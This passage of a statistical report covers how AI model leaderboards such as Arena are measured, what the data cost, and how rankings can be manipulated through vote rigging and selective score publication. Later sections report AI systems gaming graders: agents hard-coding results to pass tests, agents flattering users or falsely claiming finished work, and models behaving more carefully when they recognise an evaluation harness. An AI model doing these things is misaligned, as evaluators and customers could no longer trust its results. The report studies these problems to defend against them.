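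Suppose the old algorithm's top five homes are a, b, c, d, e and the new one's are b, c, a, f, g. A coin toss decides which algorithm goes first. If the old one does, it contributes a and the new one contributes b. The next unused home is c for both, so c joins the list without counting for either. The old algorithm then adds d and the new one adds f. The visitor sees a, b, c, d, f, and a booking of b or f counts for the new algorithm. The coin toss gives each algorithm an equal chance of getting the higher place in a pair.

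Interleaving needed about one fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test for similar statistical power. In 29 cases where Airbnb ran both, the two methods favored the same algorithm 82% of the time. Some of the disagreements may have been chance errors in the A/B tests, but an 18% disagreement rate is a good reason to keep the slower A/B test for the final decision. Airbnb uses interleaving to choose which algorithms should go on to an A/B test.

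Interleaving needs a smaller sample partly because each person sees both versions. *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* (2023) shows mathematically that it also makes fewer errors than A/B testing when users stop looking once they have found something relevant. For example, a visitor who sees only mediocre homes may still book one. If the same list includes a better home from the other algorithm, the visitor books that one instead, which makes the difference between the algorithms easier to see.

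Combining two agents' work is much harder. The changes in the payment fix depend on one another, so the team can't take half from A and half from B. If B took over from A after ten steps, it would start with A's files and mistakes. Running both agents in full would double the cost and require the engineer to supervise two hour-long repairs, and what the engineer learned from one would influence how they corrected the other. The agents also can't both take some actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

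A team can still recover part of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues note that many companies use data from before an experiment to reduce the noise in its results. Our team could have a program predict each task's difficulty from the engineer's opening message and past record, then compare how far A and B exceed the predictions. If the predictions accounted for 30% of the variance in success, the team would need about 13,300 tasks per model instead of 19,000. The predictions must use only information from before the model's first action, since the model influences everything after that.

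### What ordinary intervals leave out

The usual formulas assume independent observations, but an engineer who likes long explanations may cast ten votes for the same reason. If each person contributes m votes, and any two votes from one person have a correlation of r, then n votes are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. Suppose 950 people each cast ten votes between A and B, with a correlation of 0.1. Their 9,500 votes are worth 5,000, and the team would need about 18,000 to get the precision it planned. The problem is probably smaller on Arena's site, where one person's votes rarely concern the same two models.

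In live sessions, the formula applies to tasks within the same session, because they share a model. Agent Arena's launch week averaged only 1.25 tasks per session, so the correction should usually be small there. If our team's sessions each contained five tasks with a correlation of 0.3, we would need about 42,000 tasks per model instead of 19,000. Separate sessions by the same engineer are less of a problem if the software draws a new model each time, since an engineer who rates generously will then do so for both models.

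On a fixed task set, repeated runs of one task form a cluster, because their results may be correlated. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) ran eight models on 21 tasks, three times per task, in an application built with the web framework Rails. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 92% of its 63 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 84%. If all the runs were independent, the margin of error on the eight-point lead would be about 11 points. If the three runs of a task always ended the same way, each model would have only 21 independent results, and the margin would be about 20 points. Comparing the two models task by task should reduce both margins, but 21 tasks are too few to separate models this close.

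The usual remedy is to resample whole clusters. The analyst draws people, sessions or tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the observations from each one, recomputes the difference, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The spread of the results gives the interval. Overly narrow intervals seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small. A published margin of ±2 points should then be between ±3.3 and ±5.

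#### Many models at once

A ranking of 69 models, like Arena's *Coding Index* of 22 November, contains 2,346 possible pairs. If all 69 were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 117 false differences. Holm's method, which evalci includes, guards against this by testing the strongest result at 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next at 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a result fails its test. Comparing three models this way raises the number of votes needed per pair from 9,500 to at most 12,600. With 69 models, each pair could need more than 31,000. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, also in evalci, is less strict and limits the expected share of reported differences that are false.

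The leader's score also tends to be too high. If ten models were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3.3 points, the highest score would be about five points too high on average. The winner of a close contest will therefore probably do a little worse in the next one.

In November 2025 Arena began publishing a "rank spread" beside each model's rank. The best rank in the spread follows the rule in the 2024 paper, and the worst rank also counts every model whose interval overlaps the model's own. In LMArena's sample calculation, OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth, with a spread from second to at least ninth.

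Rank spreads are useful for reading a whole table, but they can miss a significant difference between two particular models. If each score has a standard error of 3.3 points, two scores must differ by about 13 points before their 95% intervals stop overlapping. But if the errors are independent, a difference of just over 9 points is statistically significant. A team choosing between two models is therefore better served by the confidence interval for the difference between their scores.

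#### Changing users and tasks

A confidence interval covers only the random error from sampling a given mix of users and tasks. That mix may change next month, and collecting more data this month doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Comparing A's lead over B from week to week gives some idea of how much the lead changes. If it changes more than the weekly intervals would predict, the overall interval is too narrow to use as a forecast.

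Giving recent sessions more weight can make a model's interval much wider. Suppose a model gets 100 sessions a day for a year, and a session's weight halves every 30 days. The interval from all 36,500 sessions is then about as wide as an unweighted one from 8,700.

#### Rare failures

The team might want to know which model deletes files without permission less often. If A does so in 1% of sessions and B in 2%, detecting the difference takes about 2,300 sessions per model, even though B does it twice as often. That many sessions would produce about 23 failures for A and 46 for B. For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, it would take about 23,500 sessions per model.

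The usual interval is also unreliable when failures are rare. If A deletes nothing in 300 sessions, the formula gives a failure rate of 0% with no margin of error, even though the true rate could easily be higher. A simple rule puts the upper 95% limit at 3 divided by the number of sessions, or 1% here. For serious failures, the team will learn more from test sessions designed to provoke them than from waiting for them. Such tests show which model fails more often under provocation, but not how often either would fail in ordinary work.

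### When a few votes decide the leader

An interval shows how much a score might vary by chance. Another way to judge a ranking is to count the votes someone would have to remove to change it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, tried this on 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. Removing two of them (0.003%) was enough to change the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another.

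Testing every possible set of votes would take too long, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and fitted the Bradley–Terry model again. Refitting confirmed every reversal, though removing an even smaller set of votes might sometimes also reverse the ranking. The check took less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

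Both influential votes were upsets in which the second-placed model lost, once to Vicuna-13b, which ranked 43rd, and once to a model that ranked 45th. Such losses strongly influence a Bradley–Terry fit because they are so unlikely given the models' scores. Another language model rated both votes as untypical of what users would prefer.

The results varied greatly between datasets.

| Votes or matches | Judges | Number removed to change the leader | Share |
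|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language models | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language models | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Expert people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Neither human nor AI judges produced consistently more stable rankings. MT-bench had the most stable ranking of the AI datasets, and Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and 80 carefully written questions may be the reason. But MT-bench has only six models, so its ranking may instead have been stable because the top model had a larger lead.

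The small percentages make the rankings look less reliable than they are. Suppose A's lead over B is just large enough to be significant. In 9,500 direct votes, A would have about 191 more wins than losses, and removing that many of its wins, or 2% of the votes, would erase the lead. In a million votes, the figure would be 1,960 wins, or 0.2%. Large datasets can detect small leads, and removing a small share of the votes can always erase a small lead. The removed votes are also chosen to change the ranking as much as possible, rather than at random. Still, a lead that two votes can reverse is far too small to justify calling one model the best.

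*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to added and reversed votes. On the same 57,477 votes, removing five votes, reversing three or adding nine was enough to change the leader. On several datasets its method found larger sets of votes than Huang and colleagues' method did (179 votes instead of 18 on WebDev Arena), so all these numbers are best read as upper limits on the smallest change that would work.

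A stricter test required the lower-ranked model to finish with its whole confidence interval above the other's. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place in the Chatbot Arena data, for example, the number of removed votes rose from 2 to 19. Random changes hardly affected the overall order. The same calculations could help someone alter a ranking deliberately, but an organiser can also use them before publication to find and check the votes that matter most.

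Removing a whole model can affect the ranking more than removing a few votes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model in the Chatbot Arena data, along with its 6.2% of the matches, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Sites regularly retire old models, so an organiser should compute the ranking with and without a model's old votes before deciding whether to drop them.

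### What the data cost

A chat vote needs two answers and a person to read them. The answers are usually cheap, and on a public site the readers are volunteers. Arena had collected 82 million votes by June 2026. At one minute per vote, those would have taken its visitors about 1.4 million hours. A company that asks its own staff to vote has to pay for their time, which at the same rate would be 158 hours for 9,500 votes.

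Agents cost much more to run. On 13 August 2026, Arena listed a median cost per task of $1.78 for Claude Opus 5 (High) and $1.38 for GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh), its highest-scoring OpenAI model. If A and B cost the same as these two, running both on one task costs $3.16. The table shows the total cost at that price for each of the earlier sample sizes.

| Evidence on agents | Model cost, 1.44-point difference | Model cost, 10-point difference | Work for people |
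|---|---|---|---|
| Direct votes | $30,000 | $630 | Comparing two finished pieces of work per vote |
| Live sessions | $60,000 | $1,230 | Little beyond normal use |
| Fixed tasks | $24,000 | $510 | Writing every task and its grader |

These totals are probably too low, because a few long tasks can push the average cost well above the median. But much of the spending on live sessions isn't an extra cost, since the engineers needed the work done anyway.

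For fixed tasks, building the grader can cost far more than running the models. FrontierCode's developers spent over 40 hours on each task. At that rate, 160 tasks would take over 6,400 hours, or more than three years of one engineer's time. A team that already has tests for its old bugs can work much faster, but it must still check that those tests accept good fixes and reject bad ones. It can reuse the tasks for later models, which spreads the cost, until the tasks become too easy.

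Later tasks in an agent session cost more because the model has to process the accumulated conversation at every turn, so Arena counts only the first three tasks. A team whose engineers work in one session all day can therefore expect to pay more than Arena's published figure. The list price per token is also a poor guide to the cost of an agent's work. Arena found that some models with lower list prices cost more in practice, because they took more steps or their users needed more turns to get what they wanted.

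Spending more per task doesn't always raise the score. In August, Claude Opus 5 cost $3.31 per task at its Max setting, almost twice as much as at High, but scored slightly lower (+11.95% against +12.19%). GLM 5.2 (Max) cost $0.21 and scored +6.74%, while GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh) cost $0.04 and scored +4.28%. In the autumn, Arena listed Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) at $6.17 per task and GPT-6.1 Sol (Max), which scored less than seven points lower, at $0.75.

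The cheaper model may cost the team more once engineers' time is included. Suppose a failed task takes 40 minutes of an engineer's time, worth $60, and model A costs $1.78 per task while model C costs $0.21. A costs less overall if its success rate is more than 2.6 percentage points higher than C's, because a gap of that size saves about $1.57 of engineers' time per task, which equals the difference in price. The team would need about 5,700 live tasks per model to detect a gap that small.

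At a hundred tasks a day shared between two models, that would take 114 working days, by which time both models would probably be out of date. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take only about eight days. I think a small team should plan its trial to detect differences of that size and, if it finds none, choose on price, speed or its engineers' preference. If the true difference between A and C is only a point or two, choosing the worse model will matter little.

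### AI judges as a cheaper substitute

Arena has built a cheaper source of votes called AutoEval, which scores new models in under an hour. It uses a reward model, a program trained on millions of human votes to score answers to prompts. The new model answers a sample of prompts from real battles, and the reward model scores both its answer to each prompt and an existing answer from another model. AutoEval converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that people would prefer the new answer, such as 70%. Arena treats these probabilities as votes, combines them with human votes on other models, and computes the ranking as usual. It labels the result "AutoEval" until enough people have voted.

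To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models that came out later. The resulting ranking correlated with the ranking from human votes at more than 0.98. In pairs drawn from more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time when their scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. Testing on later models was the right design because it matches how Arena uses AutoEval.

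The correlation is of limited use to a team choosing among leading models, because a list that runs from very weak to very strong models can have a correlation of 0.98 even if neighbouring models are often in the wrong order. Arena says that live votes can't separate models within 5 points of each other, so the votes also can't show whether AutoEval orders those models correctly.

An organiser could cheaply collect a million artificial votes and get a tiny confidence interval. But if the reward model overrates a certain style by 8 points, every vote will include that error, and the interval will narrow around the wrong number. People's tastes also change, so the reward model needs a continuing supply of human votes. AutoEval therefore works best for choosing which models to test fully. It also has the same limits as the votes it imitates, so it can't show whether an agent fixed the payment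 test.

General language models can act as judges without special training, but Arena reports that its reward model predicts people's text preferences 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5. In Arena's study, such judges also chose their own answers 70% more often than people did. If people chose a model's answer in 30 of 100 comparisons, the model acting as judge would choose it in 51. On Arena's scale, this would turn a 147-point deficit into a 7-point lead.

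A judge that prefers its own answers may be right, since a strong model may well have written the better one. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate justified preference from harmful preference. Much of the preference was justified. The harmful part appeared mainly when the judge had got the task wrong and then favoured its own wrong answer. Even strong models make mistakes on the hardest tasks, so an organiser can't assume that a stronger judge will solve the problem there. It would be safer to exclude a judge from any comparison involving its own maker's models and to give it the test results or sources it needs.

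The team can also use people to correct a judge's errors. Suppose an AI judge passes 70% of 10,000 tasks, and engineers check a random 500 of them. In that sample, the judge also passes 70%, but the engineers pass 64%, because the judge wrongly passes 8% and wrongly fails 2%. Subtracting the six-point difference from the judge's overall pass rate gives an estimate of 64% for all the tasks, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. Without the judge, the engineers' 500 checks would give a standard error of 2.1 points, and they would need almost 1,100 checks to be as precise as the combined estimate. The team would have to repeat the checks for each model, since the judge may be more lenient towards one than another.

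## Guarding a ranking against manipulation

The errors in the previous section arise by chance, but people also have reasons to raise a score on purpose, because a high rank is worth money. Developers can choose which results to publish, and voters can favour a model regardless of its answers. AI systems can also learn to satisfy a grader or a user without doing better work.

### Publishing only the best score

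A company about to release a model usually has several candidate versions. Arena lets it test them under codenames, see their scores and release the one that did best.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how common this was. Between January and March 2025 they collected about 5,900 battles from the site and asked the anonymous models to identify their developers. Shortly before it launched Llama 4, Meta was testing 27 unreleased models on the main ranking and 16 more on the vision ranking. Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. The paper discloses that eight of the thirteen researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

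Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the highest score raises the published score on average, even if the versions are identical. Suppose a company tests two copies of a model whose true score is 1,200, and chance makes each measured score ten points too high or ten points too low. The higher score is 1,210 in three of the four equally likely cases and 1,190 only when both scores are too low. The company therefore publishes 1,205 on average, five points above the true score.

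A slightly larger simulation gives each score a more realistic error. After n votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6.3 for 3,000. The table shows how far the highest score exceeds the variants' average true score, over many repetitions. In the last two columns, the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

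| Variants tested | Identical, 1,000 votes each | Identical, 3,000 votes each | Different, 3,000 votes each | Part of the previous column due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +6 | +4 | +12 | 1 |
| 5 | +13 | +7 | +24 | 2 |
| 10 | +17 | +10 | +32 | 3 |
| 27 | +22 | +13 | +42 | 4 |
| 50 | +25 | +14 | +47 | 4 |

Singh and colleagues calculated larger gains because their formula gives an upper limit. For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, the limit is about 18 points if the variants are identical and 56 if they differ. Their main simulation put the gain from 20 variants at about 50 points, but a summary box in the same paper gives 100 points for ten.

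*The Leaderboard Illusion* also tested this on the real site. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the 32B model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. It was right that chance can explain the 17-point gap, but a company can exploit chance by publishing the higher of two such scores. The 38-point gap between the different versions is slightly too large for chance to explain, so one of them was probably better at winning votes.

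In LMArena's own simulation, the gain from luck was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. In the technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena mainly objected that Singh and colleagues had combined this luck with the benefit of finding a better model, which is part of what a benchmark is for. The last two columns support the distinction. When the variants differ, only 4 of the 47 points come from luck, and the company releases a model that voters do like more.

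A buyer gains from the choice of the best variant if the variants differ in something the buyer values. The ranking is still unfair to a developer with only one attempt, whose typical model competes with the best of another developer's fifty. If the variants differ mainly in how well they charm Arena's visitors, the buyer gets a more charming model but little other benefit.

#### Arena's changes to its rules

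Fresh votes on the released model remove the part of its rating due to luck, but only gradually if the old votes stay in the fit. If 3,000 votes left a model 14 points too high, 3,000 fresh votes would reduce the error to 7 points, and 27,000 would reduce it to about 1.4. Discarding the old votes would remove the error at once.

In May 2025 LMArena promised to mark a score as "provisional" until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. A developer that tested exactly ten would not have received the label, despite an expected gain of 10 to 17 points from luck alone. On 18 September 2025 LMArena introduced a broader "preliminary" tag, which applies even if the developer tested only one version. The current policy doesn't specify how many fresh votes a model needs before the tag is removed.

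Arena still lets developers test several variants, subject to capacity. Once it starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test or withhold the score, but a developer can withdraw an unreleased model at any time. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit developers to about three variants at once and to publish every score permanently, including those of variants that were never released. Publishing every score would help readers most, because they could then see whether a score of 1,205 came from a single variant or was the best of 27.

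Without those scores, readers can check how a model's score changes once it is no longer marked preliminary. A single drop is weak evidence, but if one company's models regularly lose ten points after release and other companies' models don't, the company is probably choosing among many noisy scores.

### When the tested model isn't the released one

Fresh votes on the released model also guard against the simpler problem of a company testing one model and releasing another. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score of 1,417, enough for second place. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the software developer Willison first reported that Maverick held this position, then added a correction saying he had missed that Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download.

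LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version of Meta's Llama 4. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". A few days later, LMArena ranked the released version 32nd.

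Style control moved the experimental version only from second to fifth, which accounts for 3 of the 30 places between the two versions. It is therefore a poor defence against a model built to win votes. Tone may explain some of the remaining gap, since style control adjusts only for the features its designers thought to measure.

Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on early problems in the services running the models. That doesn't explain the difference in rank, since Meta had described the tested version as experimental. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

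By April 2026, Arena required companies that wanted a score before a model's general release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models were identical, to release the model within two weeks, and to keep it available for at least 30 days. If the models differed, Arena would remove the entry until it could test the public version.

Even with a written promise, someone has to compare the two models to detect a substitution. With 3,000 votes before release and 2,000 after it, Arena would have an 80% chance of detecting a 28-point drop in score, but it would usually miss a 10-point drop. A buyer can check without collecting new votes by sending some of the prompts from published battles to the model on sale. If its answers are much shorter or plainer than the ones that won the votes, the score belongs to a different model or to different settings.

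### Voters who recognise the models

Someone who wants to promote model A by voting has to recognise its answers. Arena discards battles in which a voter asks the models for their names, but models also differ in their wording. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes an attacker who gives the models chosen prompts outside the site and trains a classifier to distinguish A's answers from those of other models. The attacker then enters the same prompts on the site to identify A's answers there. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) applies the idea to rankings of image models.

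Even an attacker who can recognize A must sit through many battles, because A appears in few of them. A win against an equally strong opponent raises a model's score by about 347/n points, where n is the number of votes it already has, so new models are the easiest to promote. If A has 3,000 votes, 43 extra wins raise its score by 5 points. On a site with 190 models, A takes part in only about 1% of battles, so the attacker needs roughly 4,100 battles to get those wins. If A has 30,000 votes, the same gain takes 430 wins and 41,000 battles.

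Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to promote a model using the other 99% of battles, in which it doesn't appear. Suppose model A ranks just below model B. A false vote for C over B lowers B's score and helps A pass it. Even a vote between C and D has some effect, because B's score depends on the estimated strength of its past opponents. The attacker identifies both models in every battle, calculates which of the four options (either model wins, a tie, or no vote) most improves A's position relative to the model above it, and chooses that one.

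The calculation is most accurate if the attacker can refit the ranking with past votes. A rougher version needs only the published scores and the Elo formula. Min and colleagues tested both versions in simulations using about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models, so the real ranking was not affected. They had warned the site about the threat in September 2024.

Researchers reported that, in a simulation, a new rigging method could improve a model's rank with hundreds of votes. The earlier method of voting only for the target needs more than 10,000 battles to move a low-ranked model up one place and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one. In one demonstration, the new method raised Microsoft's Phi-3-small by 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes moved it by one. However, it takes fewer votes to gain places where many models have similar scores. Arena also now has far more votes than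 the simulation did, so an established model would probably be much harder to move today.

#### What voters could still do

The perturbation analysis by Oyarhoseini and colleagues, completed in May 2026, suggests that the scoring method offers little protection against manipulation. Adding nine well-chosen votes to 57,477 was enough to change the leader (see the section on sample size). The same calculation can be used to promote or demote a chosen model, and they report that it needs fewer votes than the method of Min and colleagues.

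Casting those nine votes would be harder than calculating them, because a voter can't choose which models the site draws. The data covered 64 models, which make 2,016 pairs. If all nine votes had to be on the same pair and the site drew all pairs equally often, the attacker would need about 18,000 battles to meet that pair nine times. The analysis also covered removing and reversing votes, which a visitor can't do. Those results matter more for an insider with database access, or for a badly designed filter that accidentally deletes the wrong votes.

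The defences that Arena has described each make one step of an attack harder.

| Defence | What it makes harder | How an attacker might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding battles in which a model names itself or its maker | Asking the models who they are | Recognising them by their wording |
| Bot checks and a daily limit on votes from each internet address | Casting thousands of votes from one computer | Using many addresses, or paying people to vote |
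| Removing overly frequent prompts | Entering the same identifying prompt repeatedly | Training the classifier on varied prompts |
| Removing users with anomalous voting patterns | Repeatedly voting against the general opinion | Casting few votes per account, or rigging only close contests |
| Delaying publication | Seeing quickly whether the votes worked | Simulating the effect on past data |

LMArena listed most of these defenses in May 2025. The filter for anomalous users seems better at catching careless voters than strategic ones. In the 2024 paper's test, ten votes for a model that half of earlier voters had preferred score 14, well below the threshold of 35. The filter therefore doesn't distinguish an attacker who rigs contests between closely matched models from an ordinary visitor.

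Careless voters are worth removing too. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* cites research by Zhao and colleagues, who found that a model's rank could shift by up to five places if 10% of votes were low-quality or hostile.

The test of voting patterns misses patient attackers, so it matters more who can get an account. LMArena was considering optional logins in May 2025. Compulsory logins would make false votes harder to cast but would drive away some genuine visitors. Publishing the full record of votes lets outsiders check the ranking but also helps attackers plan.

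An organiser can look for an attack by computing each model's score separately for new and long-standing users. If model A beats model B 60% of the time among accounts created this week and 50% among older ones, the organiser should examine the new votes before publishing. New users may just have different tastes, but then the difference should persist and appear across many models. Our team faces less risk because it knows who its voters are, but it should still limit how many votes each engineer can cast, since one enthusiast could otherwise decide the result.

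### Systems that learn the grader

A system's score can rise without anyone casting a false vote. Every grader checks only some of what its owner wants, so training or selecting a model by the grader's score rewards any change that raises the score, whether or not the work gets better.

Singh and colleagues measured how much training on Chatbot Arena data can raise a model's score on a fixed task set. They trained versions of one model with the same training budget but different shares of Arena data, then tested them on ArenaHard, where a language model judges answers to 500 prompts. The version trained without Arena data beat Llama 3.1 8B 23.5% of the time, while the version trained with 70% Arena data beat it 49.9% of the time. Their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was nearly the same, at 66.5% and 65.9% respectively.

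LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the result isn't direct evidence about LMArena's own ranking. But the experiment is good evidence that, with a fixed grader, training on data similar to the test prompts can double a score. It doesn't show how much of the gain reflected real improvement. The model may have become better at the kind of request that Arena's visitors make, which MMLU wouldn't detect because it doesn't test open-ended answers. Having people judge the model's answers to new prompts of the same kind would have settled the question. In other cases the gain was plainly false, as when agents on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard hard-coded plausible results to pass the tests.

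Private testing gives developers more of this data. When Cohere went from one variant on the site to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues also point out that a developer who serves a model through its own interface receives every prompt sent to that model. Each model's maker will likewise have seen our team's private tasks after the first run, unless the model runs on the team's own computers. The team should check whether its contracts forbid training on its requests, keep the grader's tests where the agent can't read them, and reserve some tasks for the final decision. If a new version of a model gains ten points on the old tasks and none on the reserved ones, it has probably learned the old tasks.

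User approval is also a grader, and fresh data doesn't correct its errors. Suppose a company tests 27 variants of an agent with so many users that luck no longer matters. The variants' true completion rates have a standard deviation of 2 points. Their ability to make users believe the work is done varies independently, and its effect on the approval rate has a standard deviation of 4 points. The variant with the highest approval rate will be about 9 points above average, but only about 2 of those points will come from completing more work. The other 7 will come from persuasion, and testing with another million sessions won't remove them.

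This can happen without the company intending it. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed how approval can reward flattery, and it can also reward agents that falsely claim to have finished a task. Arena's full reviews of sampled sessions are a better defence than collecting more clicks. But a developer who trained against the AI judges could learn to satisfy them too, so an organiser also needs some checks by people whose judgements are never shared with developers.

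### What protects live sessions

Random assignment stops a company from steering easy tasks or friendly users towards its model in live sessions, and stops fans from choosing their favourite model. A user who approves everything raises all the models' averages by similar amounts, which hardly affects the differences between them.

When identities are hidden, an attacker has to recognise the model. This is harder in one way in Agent Mode than in a chat battle, because Agent Mode never reveals the orchestrator's name. But a long session gives the attacker more evidence, such as the order in which the agent uses its tools.

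Neither protection would stop an attacker who could recognise model A. If 50 models shared Agent Arena's roughly 650,000 new sessions a week equally and users rated one session in ten, A would get 1,300 ratings a week. If half of those were favourable, 27 false approvals would raise A's approval rate for that week by one percentage point. The attacker would need about 1,350 sessions to encounter A 27 times. An extra point on Task Completion adds only a quarter of a point to net improvement, but the attacker could also praise A and accept its every correction, and could help A further by disapproving of its rivals in the remaining sessions.

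The protections do even less about the model's own behaviour. Random assignment accurately estimates A's effect on approval, but that includes any effect of flattery or of hiding unfinished work. Hiding A's name doesn't help, because flattery also works on people who don't know which model they are using. A model might also recognise Arena's harness from its instructions and tools, and behave more carefully there than it would when working for a customer.

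This report has no direct evidence that anyone has gamed Agent Arena. The studies of vote rigging all predate its launch, so they don't estimate how many false sessions an attack on it would need. In its changelog from June to late October 2026, Arena explained its revisions of Steerability and Bash Recovery as corrections of faulty measurement and did not mention manipulation. This is weak reassurance, because a company has reasons not to publicise attacks and might not notice a successful one.

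A reader can still check Arena's measures against each other. If a model ranks near the top for Task Completion and praise but near the bottom of the Alignment Index, its users may be approving work it hasn't done. Our team can do a similar check in its own trial by comparing its engineers' approvals with the results still in use two weeks later.

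## Comparing vote and outcome rankings of the same systems

A chat vote is far cheaper to collect than the outcome of an hour-long agent session, so a team would save money if vote rankings predicted which agents get work done. Anyone with both rankings can check how well they agree. It is harder to make sure that both rankings cover the same systems and that the disagreements between them aren't just noise.

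### How to measure agreement

The first step is to match the entries exactly. A model at two reasoning settings counts as two systems, and similar names can refer to different systems. For example, Arena's changelog for October 2026 lists Muse Wonder (Max) and Muse Wonder Full (Max) separately, so an analyst shouldn't pair a vote score for one with an outcome score for the other. Ideally, both rankings would also use the same harness and cover the same weeks. *CoArena* (2026) describes a stricter setup for ranking computer-use agents by votes, in which both agents run the same task at the same time in identical environments.

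The analyst then numbers the n shared systems from 1 to n in each ranking. If d is the difference between a system's two positions, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

It equals 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Chance errors in either ranking usually pull the correlation towards zero. Let r be a ranking's reliability, the share of the variation in its scores that comes from true differences between the systems. As an approximation,

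expected correlation = true correlation × √(r for votes × r for outcomes).

If two methods would rank the systems identically without measurement noise, reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 would lower their correlation to about 0.63. An analyst with the raw data can also resample the voters and the sessions to see how much the correlation varies.

The last step is to check, for each pair of systems that the two rankings order differently, whether the vote gap and the outcome gap are both larger than chance would produce.

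### Eight models on two of Arena's rankings

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked models for software and IT services using about 3.1 million chat votes. Its Coding Index of the same date used outcomes from agent sessions. The table shows eight models that appear on both rankings under the same names and settings.

| Model | Vote rank (of 427) | Coding Index rank (of 69) | Order among the eight, votes | Order among the eight, outcomes |
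|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) | 11 | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max) | 14 | 24 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 15 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Beam 1.0 | 96 | 58 | 7 | 7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 134 | 65 | 8 | 8 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so the correlation is 1 − 72/504, or 0.86. Much of this agreement comes from the last two models, which are clearly weaker than the rest by either method. Without them the correlation is 0.66, and two unrelated rankings of six models would agree at least that well about 9% of the time.

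The six leading models are also very close in the votes, spanning only 22 points. How much of this spread is due to chance depends on the number of votes for each model. In a web development ranking from February 2026, Arena (2026) gave a margin of ±17 points for a model with 1,625 votes, ±12 for one with 2,916 and ±8 for one with 9,892. If each of the six had a margin of ±12, about half the variation in their vote scores would be chance. Even if the Coding Index were 90% reliable, two methods that truly agreed would then show a correlation of about 0.66, the same as in the table. The results for these six models are therefore no evidence that the two methods disagree, and only weak evidence that they agree.

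Four of the 28 pairs change order. Voters put GPT-6.1 Sol 4 points above GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1 point above it, but these gaps are too small for live votes to separate the models. Voters also put Gemini 4 Carbon 8 points above Gemini 4 Neon and 15 above Claude Opus 5.5, while on the Coding Index Carbon scores 36 points below Neon and 24 below Opus. Each vote score has a margin of ±12, so a gap must be about 17 points to be significant, and chance could explain these reversals too.

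Whether the vote and outcome rankings agree also depends on which outcome is measured. On Task Completion alone, Carbon is ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, as it is in the votes. But GPT-6 Astra is 5 points ahead of Carbon on that measure, although voters put it 22 points behind. This reversal does not appear on the full index.

#### Differences in users and tasks

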